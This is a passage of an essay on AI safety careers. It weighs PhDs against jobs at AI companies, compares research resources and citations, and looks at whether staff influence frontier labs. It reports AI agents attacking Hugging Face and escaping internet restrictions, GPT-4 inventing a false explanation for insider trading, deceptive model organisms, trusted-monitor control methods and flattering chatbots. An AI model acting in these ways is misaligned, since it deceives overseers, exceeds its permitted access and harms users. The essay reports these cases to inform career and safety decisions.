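If a PhD halves her output while she is a student and doubles it afterwards (p = 0.5 and r = 2), her total output takes 7.5 years to match what she would have produced without the PhD. The table gives this break-even time for other values of p and r.

| Output after the PhD (r) | No useful work during the PhD (p = 0) | Half the normal output (p = 0.5) | Four-fifths (p = 0.8) |
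|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 years | 17.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 15 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 6.25 years | 5.5 years |

The value of r is harder to estimate, because it compares the student with the person she would have become after five years in a job. If the critic is right that engineers learn research as well as PhD students do, r is about 1 and the PhD never makes up for the lost output. One commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* found a threefold improvement plausible, because a few researchers account for much of the progress. If r is 3, the PhD makes up for the lost output within eight years, even if she does nothing useful as a student.

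80,000 Hours is optimistic about p, saying that someone with a good supervisor and topic could do as much good during a PhD as in another junior job, since the first years of any career go largely on learning the basics. With p = 1 she loses nothing by doing the PhD, and gains if r is above 1. Timelines then matter little, as 80,000 Hours says, but they matter a great deal to a student whose supervisor has no interest in safety. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, makes a similar exception in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* for a PhD done purely to build skills, which he says looks worse if very little time is left. He also calls it a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether the job requires one.

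Shorter timelines should still reduce the number of people who do PhDs. If p is 0.5 and AI is 15 years away, a PhD is worthwhile for anyone whose later output it raises by more than 25%. If AI is seven years away, the increase has to be more than 125%, and fewer people will benefit that much. A reader suggested to Lawsen that shorter timelines therefore raise the standard of personal fit that a PhD requires. Both views can be right, because a gifted student with an excellent supervisor may do best with a PhD on most timelines, while advisers should recommend one to fewer people than in 2021.

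### Uncertain timelines

Nobody knows T, and 80,000 Hours argues that this uncertainty lowers the expected loss from delay. Suppose p is 0.5, r is 2, and the student thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 3, 8 or 20 years.

| AI arrives after | Output with a PhD | Output without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 8 years | 8.5 | 8 | +0.5 |
| 20 years | 32.5 | 20 | +12.5 |
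| Average | 14.2 | 10.3 | +3.8 |

The PhD is much better on average, even though she thinks there is a one in three chance that AI arrives before she finishes it. Almost all of the gain comes from the 20-year case.

That result assumes a year of research is worth the same in all three cases. Krueger suspected that the early cases might be hopeless, in which case people should plan for the later ones. A reader of his 2022 update argued the opposite, because if the field keeps growing and AI takes 20 years to arrive, far more people will have worked on the problem by then and each person's contribution will matter less. The reader guessed that work loses about nine-tenths of its value for every extra decade AI takes to arrive, while another reader guessed that its value falls by a factor of three to five.

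Their guesses lead to different decisions. The student in the example should still do the PhD if value falls threefold per decade, but take the job if it falls tenfold. The answer changes at a factor of about four, which is inside the second reader's range. Two people who agree on the forecasts and the benefits of a PhD could therefore still give her opposite advice because they disagree about how crowded the field will become.

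She can also leave early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* stresses that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in for six years, though leaving may upset a supervisor. If she learns after one year that AI is two years away and finds a job at once, she loses 0.5 units instead of 1.5. That makes the PhD and the job almost equal even if value falls tenfold per decade. But this depends on her getting a warning she believes and finding a job when many others may also be looking.

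### The latest forecasts

In October 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest estimates by a prominent researcher. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes him as seeing a real chance that within 6 to 18 months there will be AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat in a fight for control. Krueger thinks the world may have only a few years to prevent such systems. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s. Most of the alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years.

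These statements are about different things. Christiano sees a real chance of disaster by early 2028, but he could still think that AI will probably take much longer. Krueger's few years are the time left to act. Still, the timescales range from about one year to well over a decade. A student who starts in autumn 2027 with p = 0.5 would break even in 2035 if r is 2 and in 2037 if r is 1.5. Both dates are far too late if disaster comes by early 2028, but possibly early enough if 80,000 Hours is right about the decade.

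By Krueger's own test, his argument now gives most newcomers little reason to start a PhD, because he wanted a new student to have 10 to 15 years and believes there may be fewer than five. The moratorium he is campaigning for would give new researchers time to finish their training. Newcomers who expect the campaign to succeed can reasonably plan for a longer timeline than the technology alone would suggest, while those who don't could help with the campaign now.

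Very short timelines don't automatically favour company jobs either. Christiano's main job is at the Alignment Research Center, an independent nonprofit, although he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. Someone who expects only two more years of useful work needs a place where she can contribute almost immediately, and for a fourth-year doctoral student, that may be her current research group.

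### Who gains if AI does the research

The break-even calculation assumes that a researcher keeps producing at the same rate until AI makes her irrelevant. AI will probably change how research works long before then. Christiano said in October that AI systems had achieved a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in a month. He expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

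Suppose a researcher spends 80% of her time on a project coding, running experiments and writing, and 20% choosing the question and judging the results. If AI takes over all of the first part, she finishes projects five times as fast, because only the 20% is left. If she can afford only enough computing power to automate half of the first part, the project takes 60% of the original time, so she works about 1.7 times as fast. In this example, AI speeds up a researcher at a well-resourced company three times as much as it does a professor with a small budget.

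Judgement also becomes more valuable. Once AI does the other 80% of the work, a researcher who halves the time she spends choosing questions and judging results doubles her output, while becoming a better programmer doesn't increase it. That supports Gleave, since a PhD is meant to teach people to choose and evaluate ideas. But a student who starts now will spend five years learning to do this, and AI may be able to do it too by then. Automation therefore favours people who can already lead research, whether at a university or a company, over those who are about to start learning.

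It may also weaken Krueger's argument about numbers. If one experienced researcher with AI agents can do what used to take a professor and eight students, training eight more people adds less research than it did in 2021. This may affect theory students most, because Christiano reports rapid progress on the kind of work they do, proving theorems. Students may still be useful for checking what the agents produce, or may go on to advise governments.

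The evidence is mixed on how much safety research AI can already do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could rely on a cheap model to score their papers, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that AI accepted the agents' explanations too readily.

A person can easily check an AI's scoring of abstracts by hand on a sample, but not its judgement of whether a rogue agent is telling the truth. Until AI systems can make such judgements reliably, safety research will need people who can tell when the systems are wrong. A PhD student could start practising that skill in her first year by testing AI-written research against her own experiments, and it would be useful before 2035.

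## What research each route makes possible

One argument for joining a frontier AI company is that the best safety research needs computing power, unreleased models and usage records that only these companies have. If so, even a talented researcher at a university or nonprofit will have to settle for less important problems.

### Papers and citations

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). The researchers narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability using a keyword search and then an OpenAI language model, which also sorted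 each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper and half its citations. The table gives the adjusted figures.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
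| Citations of those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |

The six universities published more papers, but the companies' papers received about three and a half times as many citations on average. That ratio covers all generative AI research, much of which is unrelated to safety. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities.

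Companies vary widely around the average. OpenAI had 278 citations per paper and Anthropic 131, but Microsoft had only 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. OpenAI and Anthropic published just over 60 papers each, against 878 from Carnegie Mellon. Some of the gap may come from selectivity, because a company can choose to publish only its most striking results, while every doctoral student needs papers. Selectivity can't explain the whole gap, because Google DeepMind averaged 72 citations across 969 papers.

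Strauss and colleagues say that their data seems to be missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including that one paper would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480. The comparison also leaves out independent safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research.

A study of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 suggests that industry papers are cited more than academic papers but are less novel (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*). Among papers from 2015, those by all-industry teams were 74% more likely than those by all-academic teams to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. The study measured novelty by how unusual the combination of works in a paper's references was. In 2020, the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as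 the median industry paper.

Teams that mixed academic and industry researchers had the most citations, although their advantage shrank once Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, field and seniority. Mixed teams' papers were also less novel than those of academic teams. Mixed teams with industry researchers as first and last authors produced work much like that of industry teams, while those with academics in both positions produced work more like that of academic teams.

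The papers Liang and colleagues studied predate ChatGPT, and Strauss and colleagues' data stop in March 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a newer collection, with 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, but they built it to compare safety with ethics rather than to compare employers. Nobody seems to have published a count of safety papers by employer for 2026.

### What citations can't show

Citations measure attention, and companies get attention for reasons besides the quality of their research. Anyone who writes about a famous model, for example, will probably cite the company that made it. Liang and colleagues also found that industry teams tend to cite other industry teams, which they call an "industry bubble", while academic teams cite both groups more evenly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern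 in research funded by large technology companies. It also estimates that industry funded 9% of AI papers in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998, so some university research depends on company money too.

Citation counts also leave out work that never becomes a paper. A company might keep a defence against misuse secret so that attackers can't learn to defeat it, or refuse permission to publish, as Carlini found at DeepMind. METR's private reports to companies have no citations, and neither does a monitoring system that catches a rogue agent. Even public safety research is easy to miss, because the field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. The main database that Strauss and colleagues used contained no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website.

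A citation doesn't show that a paper reduced any risk. Many people who cite OpenAI's paper on human feedback probably want to make their models more useful, and people still disagree about how the method affects safety.

For someone choosing a job, the biggest gap in this evidence is that citations don't show what the same researcher would have done elsewhere. Company papers in Strauss and colleagues' data averaged 56 more citations than university papers. Suppose the people companies hire would have averaged 28 more citations per paper than the university average even if they had worked at a university. Working at a company then adds only the other 28, half of the apparent advantage. Liang and colleagues controlled for seniority and past citations, which helps, but they note that most industry researchers trained at universities and that the data can't capture what those researchers learned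 there.

### What companies study and what they leave out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback, 24% on mechanistic interpretability, 13% on robustness (making models behave acceptably in unusual situations or under attack) and 11% on safety evaluations. Only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous in order to study them. None was mainly about the risks of many AI systems interacting, and none was on control, which means preventing harm from a model even if it is misaligned.

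The mapping attributes this pattern to three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Model organisms do little for products, may alarm the public, and could increase a company's legal liability by showing that it knew of a danger. The mapping predicted that such work would progress slowly without outside funding, though Anthropic, which pioneered model organisms, might continue anyway.

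It also predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. That seems to have happened, because Irving now describes monitoring as a large part of every company's plan. Multi-agent safety looked like a more serious gap after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. The zero in the mapping is a little unfair to Google DeepMind, because the search missed some of its relevant papers due to their titles or first authors.

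Strauss and colleagues were more interested in harm from products already in use. They searched titles and abstracts for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, and found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies published eight. Neither published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Research on bias and ethics had become almost entirely academic.

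Hallucinations and coding errors made up about twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities', though companies published 24 papers on them and universities 28. Customers complain about these errors, so the difference fits the mapping's account of incentives.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give researchers more data about products in use, and their list of neglected subjects reflects that aim. Someone mainly worried about extinction may not mind that companies have written little about copyright. She has more reason to worry that both studies found little work on the safety of AI agents, at least until early 2025. A researcher outside the companies can choose such a subject without showing that it helps a product, if she can find funding.

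### Research with human participants

Studies of how AI affects people need different resources. For *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers in Canada surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. People in every discipline said they would value doing more research with human participants, though technical researchers were less enthusiastic than social scientists.

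Lack of time was the biggest obstacle on average, followed by lack of money. Money can limit safety researchers even when they don't need more computing hardware. One academic had fully planned a study of how people interact with AI, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant, because it would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

Several interviewees doubted that evidence from companies was rigorous or neutral, and two cited Facebook's 2014 experiment on whether emotions spread between its users as an ethical failure. But interviewees also recognised that companies have talented researchers and data on real use at a scale nobody else can match. One academic thought that companies doing risky research should behave more like universities. Nonprofits often lack formal ethics review for studies of people.

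Fourteen of the 17 interviewees were academics and only one worked in industry, so these are largely outsiders' opinions of companies. People who volunteered for an interview were also probably keener than average on human research. The reports of a difference in cost and a lack of ethics boards are easier to trust, because the participants were describing their own work.

### Computing power

University researchers have far less computing power than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at once, and about 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

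Most published research on large general-purpose AI models doesn't use much computing power. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on these models at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and industry researchers led 1,425. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, took significantly more GPUs than other kinds of work, and 13% of the papers were about it.

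The true figures are probably somewhat higher. Only about one paper in six includes the number of GPUs used. When Hao and colleagues asked authors, 46% said they had used more than they reported in their paper, often because they had left out some experiments.

The surveyed projects took a median of 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, which a company cluster with 10,000 similar GPUs could supply in just over an hour. A company researcher who gets such a cluster for one afternoon can try several versions of an experiment that would take a professor's group years. Researchers with four GPUs choose questions they can answer with four, so a median of four GPUs doesn't prove that four are enough for the most important questions.

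Hao and colleagues found that more computing power is associated with more citations, and that the link is stronger for total processing power than for the number of GPUs. They caution that reputation and connections probably contribute, since well-equipped institutions tend to have those too. A 2026 study of papers on language processing is titled *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*.

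Governments provide some help. An American pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But the foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. A particular group may therefore have far more or far less than the typical four GPUs, so it makes sense for a student to ask about its resources before joining.

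Independent organisations vary even more in computing power. A two-person nonprofit may have less than a university group, while Bengio's LawZero could afford a lot.

### Access to models and data

More chips won't let a researcher look inside a model that its developer keeps private. Anyone can pay to send questions to a company's released models and study the answers. Researchers can also download an open model's weights (its internal numbers), examine how it works and train it further. The papers that Hao and colleagues collected used Meta's open Llama models most often, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series.

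Researchers can do a lot of safety research on open models, but their findings might not hold for more capable closed models. Nobody seems to have counted how many academics can study the weights of the leading closed models or test them before release. Strauss and colleagues say that companies usually keep the right to approve what their academic partners publish. Embedded evaluators have recently gained better access, but so far only a handful of people have such positions.

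Companies also have information that outsiders rarely see, including records of conversations, safety incident reports, the data used to shape a model's behaviour and internal test results. A professor who wants to know whether chatbots make lonely people more dependent can recruit volunteers and follow them for months. A company could search its own records for warning signs in a few days, but it might not want to publish what it found.

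### Influential results and what they needed

Most of the best-known results from companies required training or inspecting large models. OpenAI's work on human feedback needed the company's own language models and people to judge their answers. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found where one of its commercial models stored concepts such as deception and unsafe code, and changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. This required access to the model's weights. In the same year Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. An outside group could try that experiment on a smaller open model, but would learn less about the largest ones.

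Independent organisations have achieved a lot with much less access. In 2023, three researchers at Apollo Research had GPT-4 play a stock trader who was supposed to obey the law. According to the mapping, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and then invented an explanation for its manager. The researchers needed little more than a well-designed scenario and ordinary access to GPT-4. At Redwood Research, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and two colleagues developed some of the first methods of control. In one, a weaker, trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden flaws. They could test this on programming problems with models already on the market. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's logs.

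Universities have produced influential theory, which needs little equipment. In 2016, Berkeley researchers described mathematically how an AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to learn from that person instead of seizing control. Academics also run large studies of people. A 2026 paper in *Science*, led by Stanford researchers, reported that flattering AI made people less inclined to repair their relationships and more dependent on the AI. The study did not require access to any non-public AI model.

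Collin Burns co-wrote influential papers at both a university and an AI company. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he worked with colleagues on open models to develop a way to search a model's internal activity for signs of whether it treats a statement as true. A group at Google DeepMind that included Rohin Shah later questioned whether such methods really detect knowledge. A year after the first paper, Burns led a study at OpenAI in which weak models supervised much stronger ones, to imitate people supervising superhuman AI. The study required a series of models up to GPT-4 that he could train further, which no university had. Moving to a company therefore changed which questions he could study, but this doesn't show that the later question was more important.

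Some of the best safety research therefore needs a company's resources, but much of the rest does not. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of work needs.

| Kind of research | Computing power | Models or data | Other needs | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Little | None | Time and mathematical skill | All three routes |
| Tests of released models | Little to moderate | Paid public access | Realistic scenarios | All three routes |
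| Interpretability of open models | A few GPUs for smaller models | Downloadable weights | Engineering skill | All three routes |
| Interpretability of the leading closed models | Large | Private weights | Company infrastructure | Companies, and a few outsiders they admit |
| Model organisms | A few GPUs for small models, many for large ones | Weights that the researcher can retrain | Care in handling dangerous models | All three routes for small models, companies for the largest |
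| Control methods | Moderate | A strong model and a weaker, trusted one | People to play the attacker | All three routes for early tests, companies for use on real agents |
| New ways of training frontier models | Very large | The company's training process | Large engineering teams | Companies |
| Investigations of incidents inside companies | Moderate | Internal logs and staff | Freedom to publish | Companies, or independent organisations they admit |
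| Studies of AI's effects on people | Little | Released models, ideally with usage records | Participants, ethics review and sometimes $300,000 or more | Universities for controlled studies, companies for usage records |

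## Whether staff can change what a company does

A company's models and computing power are less useful to a safety researcher if managers ignore her findings. 80,000 Hours advises people not to join a company mainly to change its decisions. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, is more hopeful. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he calls the record of holding these companies to account "pretty remarkable" given how little effort has gone into it. He thinks many employees want to do the right thing, and that companies fear losing talent if their staff decide they work for the bad guys. But he credits journalists and campaigners as well as staff, so his assessment doesn't show how much an employee can achieve alone.

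### Four means of influence

Employees can influence a company through their ordinary work, argument, collective pressure or resigning publicly. Each would leave different evidence if it worked.

| Means | What staff do | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the safety work | Build safeguards, run tests, write policies | The company relies on the work even when that is costly, and would probably have lacked it otherwise |
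| Arguing inside | Object before managers decide | Managers change the plan after the objection, for the reason the objectors gave |
| Collective pressure | Sign letters or threaten to leave together | The company grants a specific demand that it had resisted |
| Leaving in public | Resign and explain why | The company makes a change that the person called for and that it had not already planned |

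The order of events alone can't show whether staff caused a company to change. Suppose forty employees ask for a pause in training on Monday, an AI agent breaks into another company's network on Tuesday, and managers pause training on Wednesday. The employees may have had no effect, or they may be the reason the managers had a plan ready. New laws, competitors, customers and the leaders' own opinions can also explain a change that seems to result from a protest.

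### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI's staff won one dispute with the company and lost another, over support for safety research. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power over four years to the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior members of the team left that spring citing a lack of support, and the team reportedly never got the computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced in May that they were leaving, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". CNBC reported that within days OpenAI had disbanded the team and begun moving some of its members elsewhere in the company.

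That same week, Vox revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Former employees gave Vox the documents. OpenAI had told at least two of them to sign within seven days, and when one refused and sought a lawyer, the company warned that he might be unable to sell his shares. Sources inside OpenAI said the news caused an uproar among staff. Sam Altman apologised the next day. Five days later, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the promises.

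The link to staff is strong in this case. Former employees supplied the evidence for a specific complaint, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that current staff were raising concerns too. Within a week, OpenAI gave up terms that dated from 2019. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but OpenAI apologised for "only changing this language now", which suggests that the publicity at least sped up the change.

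The press deserves much of the credit, because most former employees had signed under pressure. The demand also cost the company little to meet and concerned every employee's pay. A fifth of the company's computing power would have cost far more, and losing it directly affected only one team.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is an example of influence through ordinary safety work. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier versions led it to build better safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The people who built them changed a product that millions use. It's unclear whether Anthropic would have built them without the policy, since it also had its reputation to protect.

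In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's pledge to pause. It said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds, that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, describes another of Anthropic's reasons. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards.

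According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, an employee who had joined Anthropic from the AI safety world, led the development of the new policy. He therefore influenced one of the company's most important decisions, though many people who worry about AI risk would have wanted him to use that influence to keep the pledge. He was also far from a typical employee, given his ties to Anthropic's president and a major funder.

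*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 16 February that safety researchers had recently resigned in public from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic published the revision to its pledge eight days later. The resignations didn't prevent the revision, though they may not have been about the pledge.

Some of the safety staff's work survived. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and grade its own progress towards public but non-binding goals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July. Some may be minor, but staff who write a safeguard into company policy can't count on it outlasting their time there.

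### The staff letter of July 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories later passed 1,200. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for anything from their employers.

The letter was only partly a case of staff pressing management. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and other senior figures. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately controlling the pace might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred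 a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' letter. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. Altman was already saying in a podcast interview that the industry might have to control its pace. The incident and the leaders' own views explain the companies' response at least as well as the signatures do.

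John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it made the possible need for coordination common knowledge. This could matter a lot inside a company, where an engineer who privately wants a slowdown may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would dismiss the idea. Berg and colleagues' survey found that alignment researchers often misjudged one another's opinions. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the number of signatures as evidence that support for such measures was stronger than people had thought.

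But the companies could endorse the letter without giving up much, because a company that supports the idea of a brake on AI development can still lobby for one that is very hard to use. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government halt training only after proving an imminent risk in court. Each order to halt would expire after 45 days.

Staff have used much stronger collective pressure before. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, accusing him of not being candid, employees threatened to leave and Altman arranged for most of them to follow him to Microsoft. OpenAI was worth little without its staff, so within days Altman returned and much of the board resigned. The directors' job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, so collective pressure does not always favour caution.

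### The training pauses and the shelved model

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. This was reinforcement learning to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

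In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around internet restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

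Incidents explain these pauses better than staff pressure does. Each pause came after a specific failure, and no public account seems to credit an employee's objection or a group's demand. Employees may still have contributed, without arguing for a pause, by building the tools that detect such failures, such as a monitor that catches an agent going online. However, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI found that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

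Anthropic's pause also came six months after it dropped its pledge. The pledge covered a different situation, but the episode suggests that a visible failure can make a company stop work even when no policy requires it.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety work can matter. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company abandoned a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its limits. Somebody at OpenAI had to produce the test result reported as the reason. Competition can't easily explain the decision, since a delay helps rivals.

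Other explanations are possible. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another escape would have been especially damaging. Altman had also been talking about a slower pace since July. The tests may have changed his mind or given him a good reason to do what he already wanted. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI's leaders planned before they saw the results.

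### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who worked on pretraining rather than safety research, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview with the Wall Street Journal, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build very powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

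Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few junior employees could have started such a public conversation without resigning.

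It is much less clear that Coxon changed Anthropic. A few days later Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, but he had already signed the staff letter in July, and both companies had recently suffered serious incidents. The resignation may have affected the timing, but there is no public evidence that it did. Coxon acknowledged that his leaving would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

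Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his appeal to researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions. By November, researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, according to more than two dozen Axios sources cited in Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Some wanted to pause training. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that staff were also discussing whether to restrict access to the strongest models. Neither article describes a company decision in the objectors' favour.

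Because Coxon's work made models more capable, his departure may also have slowed Anthropic very slightly. A safety researcher who resigns gives up her safety work, so resigning does more good than staying only if the publicity achieves more than that work would have.

### The safety researchers whom OpenAI fired

Staff who argue inside a company can also lose their jobs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three employees OpenAI fired in the autumn, had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. OpenAI denies that it fired them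 for raising concerns.

OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the three that companies must jointly commit to keeping their models open to monitoring. The argument may have persuaded them, or they may have always thought so. A better test would be whether OpenAI turns down a more powerful design because its staff couldn't monitor it. The public might never find out, since model designs are among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

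### Changes that outsiders forced

Outsiders have sometimes got quicker results than staff. In the same month as the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky a week after demonstrating it. People had noticed that it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who alleged that OpenAI had copied her voice after she declined to provide it. Johansson was famous and had a possible legal claim. Leike's public criticism, by contrast, did not save his team.

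Governments can force changes that last longer. Anthropic says California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company can revise its own policy whenever it likes but can't repeal a law, though it can lobby for a weaker one. Wiblin says Anthropic's draft bill would block most of the state requirements.

Company staff may still have influenced these laws. Anthropic says its scaling policy and similar ones at other companies helped to inform them, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. If it is right, the people who wrote the first policy may have had their most lasting effect through legislators, who could impose the idea on every company at once.

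### Why the public record misleads

Most successful objections inside a company never become public. If a researcher persuades her manager to delay a release by a month, confidentiality rules may stop her from telling anyone, and the company has little reason to announce that it nearly made a mistake. The public knows about Nicholas Carlini's note opposing the release of Mythos only because a newspaper profile quoted it. People who lose such arguments, by contrast, can resign and tell the press why.

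Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections in a year and 20 succeed, but outsiders hear about only one of the successes. Of the 80 failures, 10 lead to public resignations. The public then sees one success in 11 cases, or 9%, when the true rate is 20%. But the public would see the same 9% if only 5 objections had succeeded and it still heard about one success and 10 resignations. The public record would then overstate staff influence, because the true rate would be 5%.

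Private testimony can't settle the matter either. Employees who stay may overestimate their influence, because believing in it helps them justify a well-paid job. Those who leave may underestimate what they achieved, since they often go just after losing an argument. It would help if companies recorded safety objections and let an outside evaluator publish how many there were and how often they led managers to change a plan.

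### What a new recruit could expect

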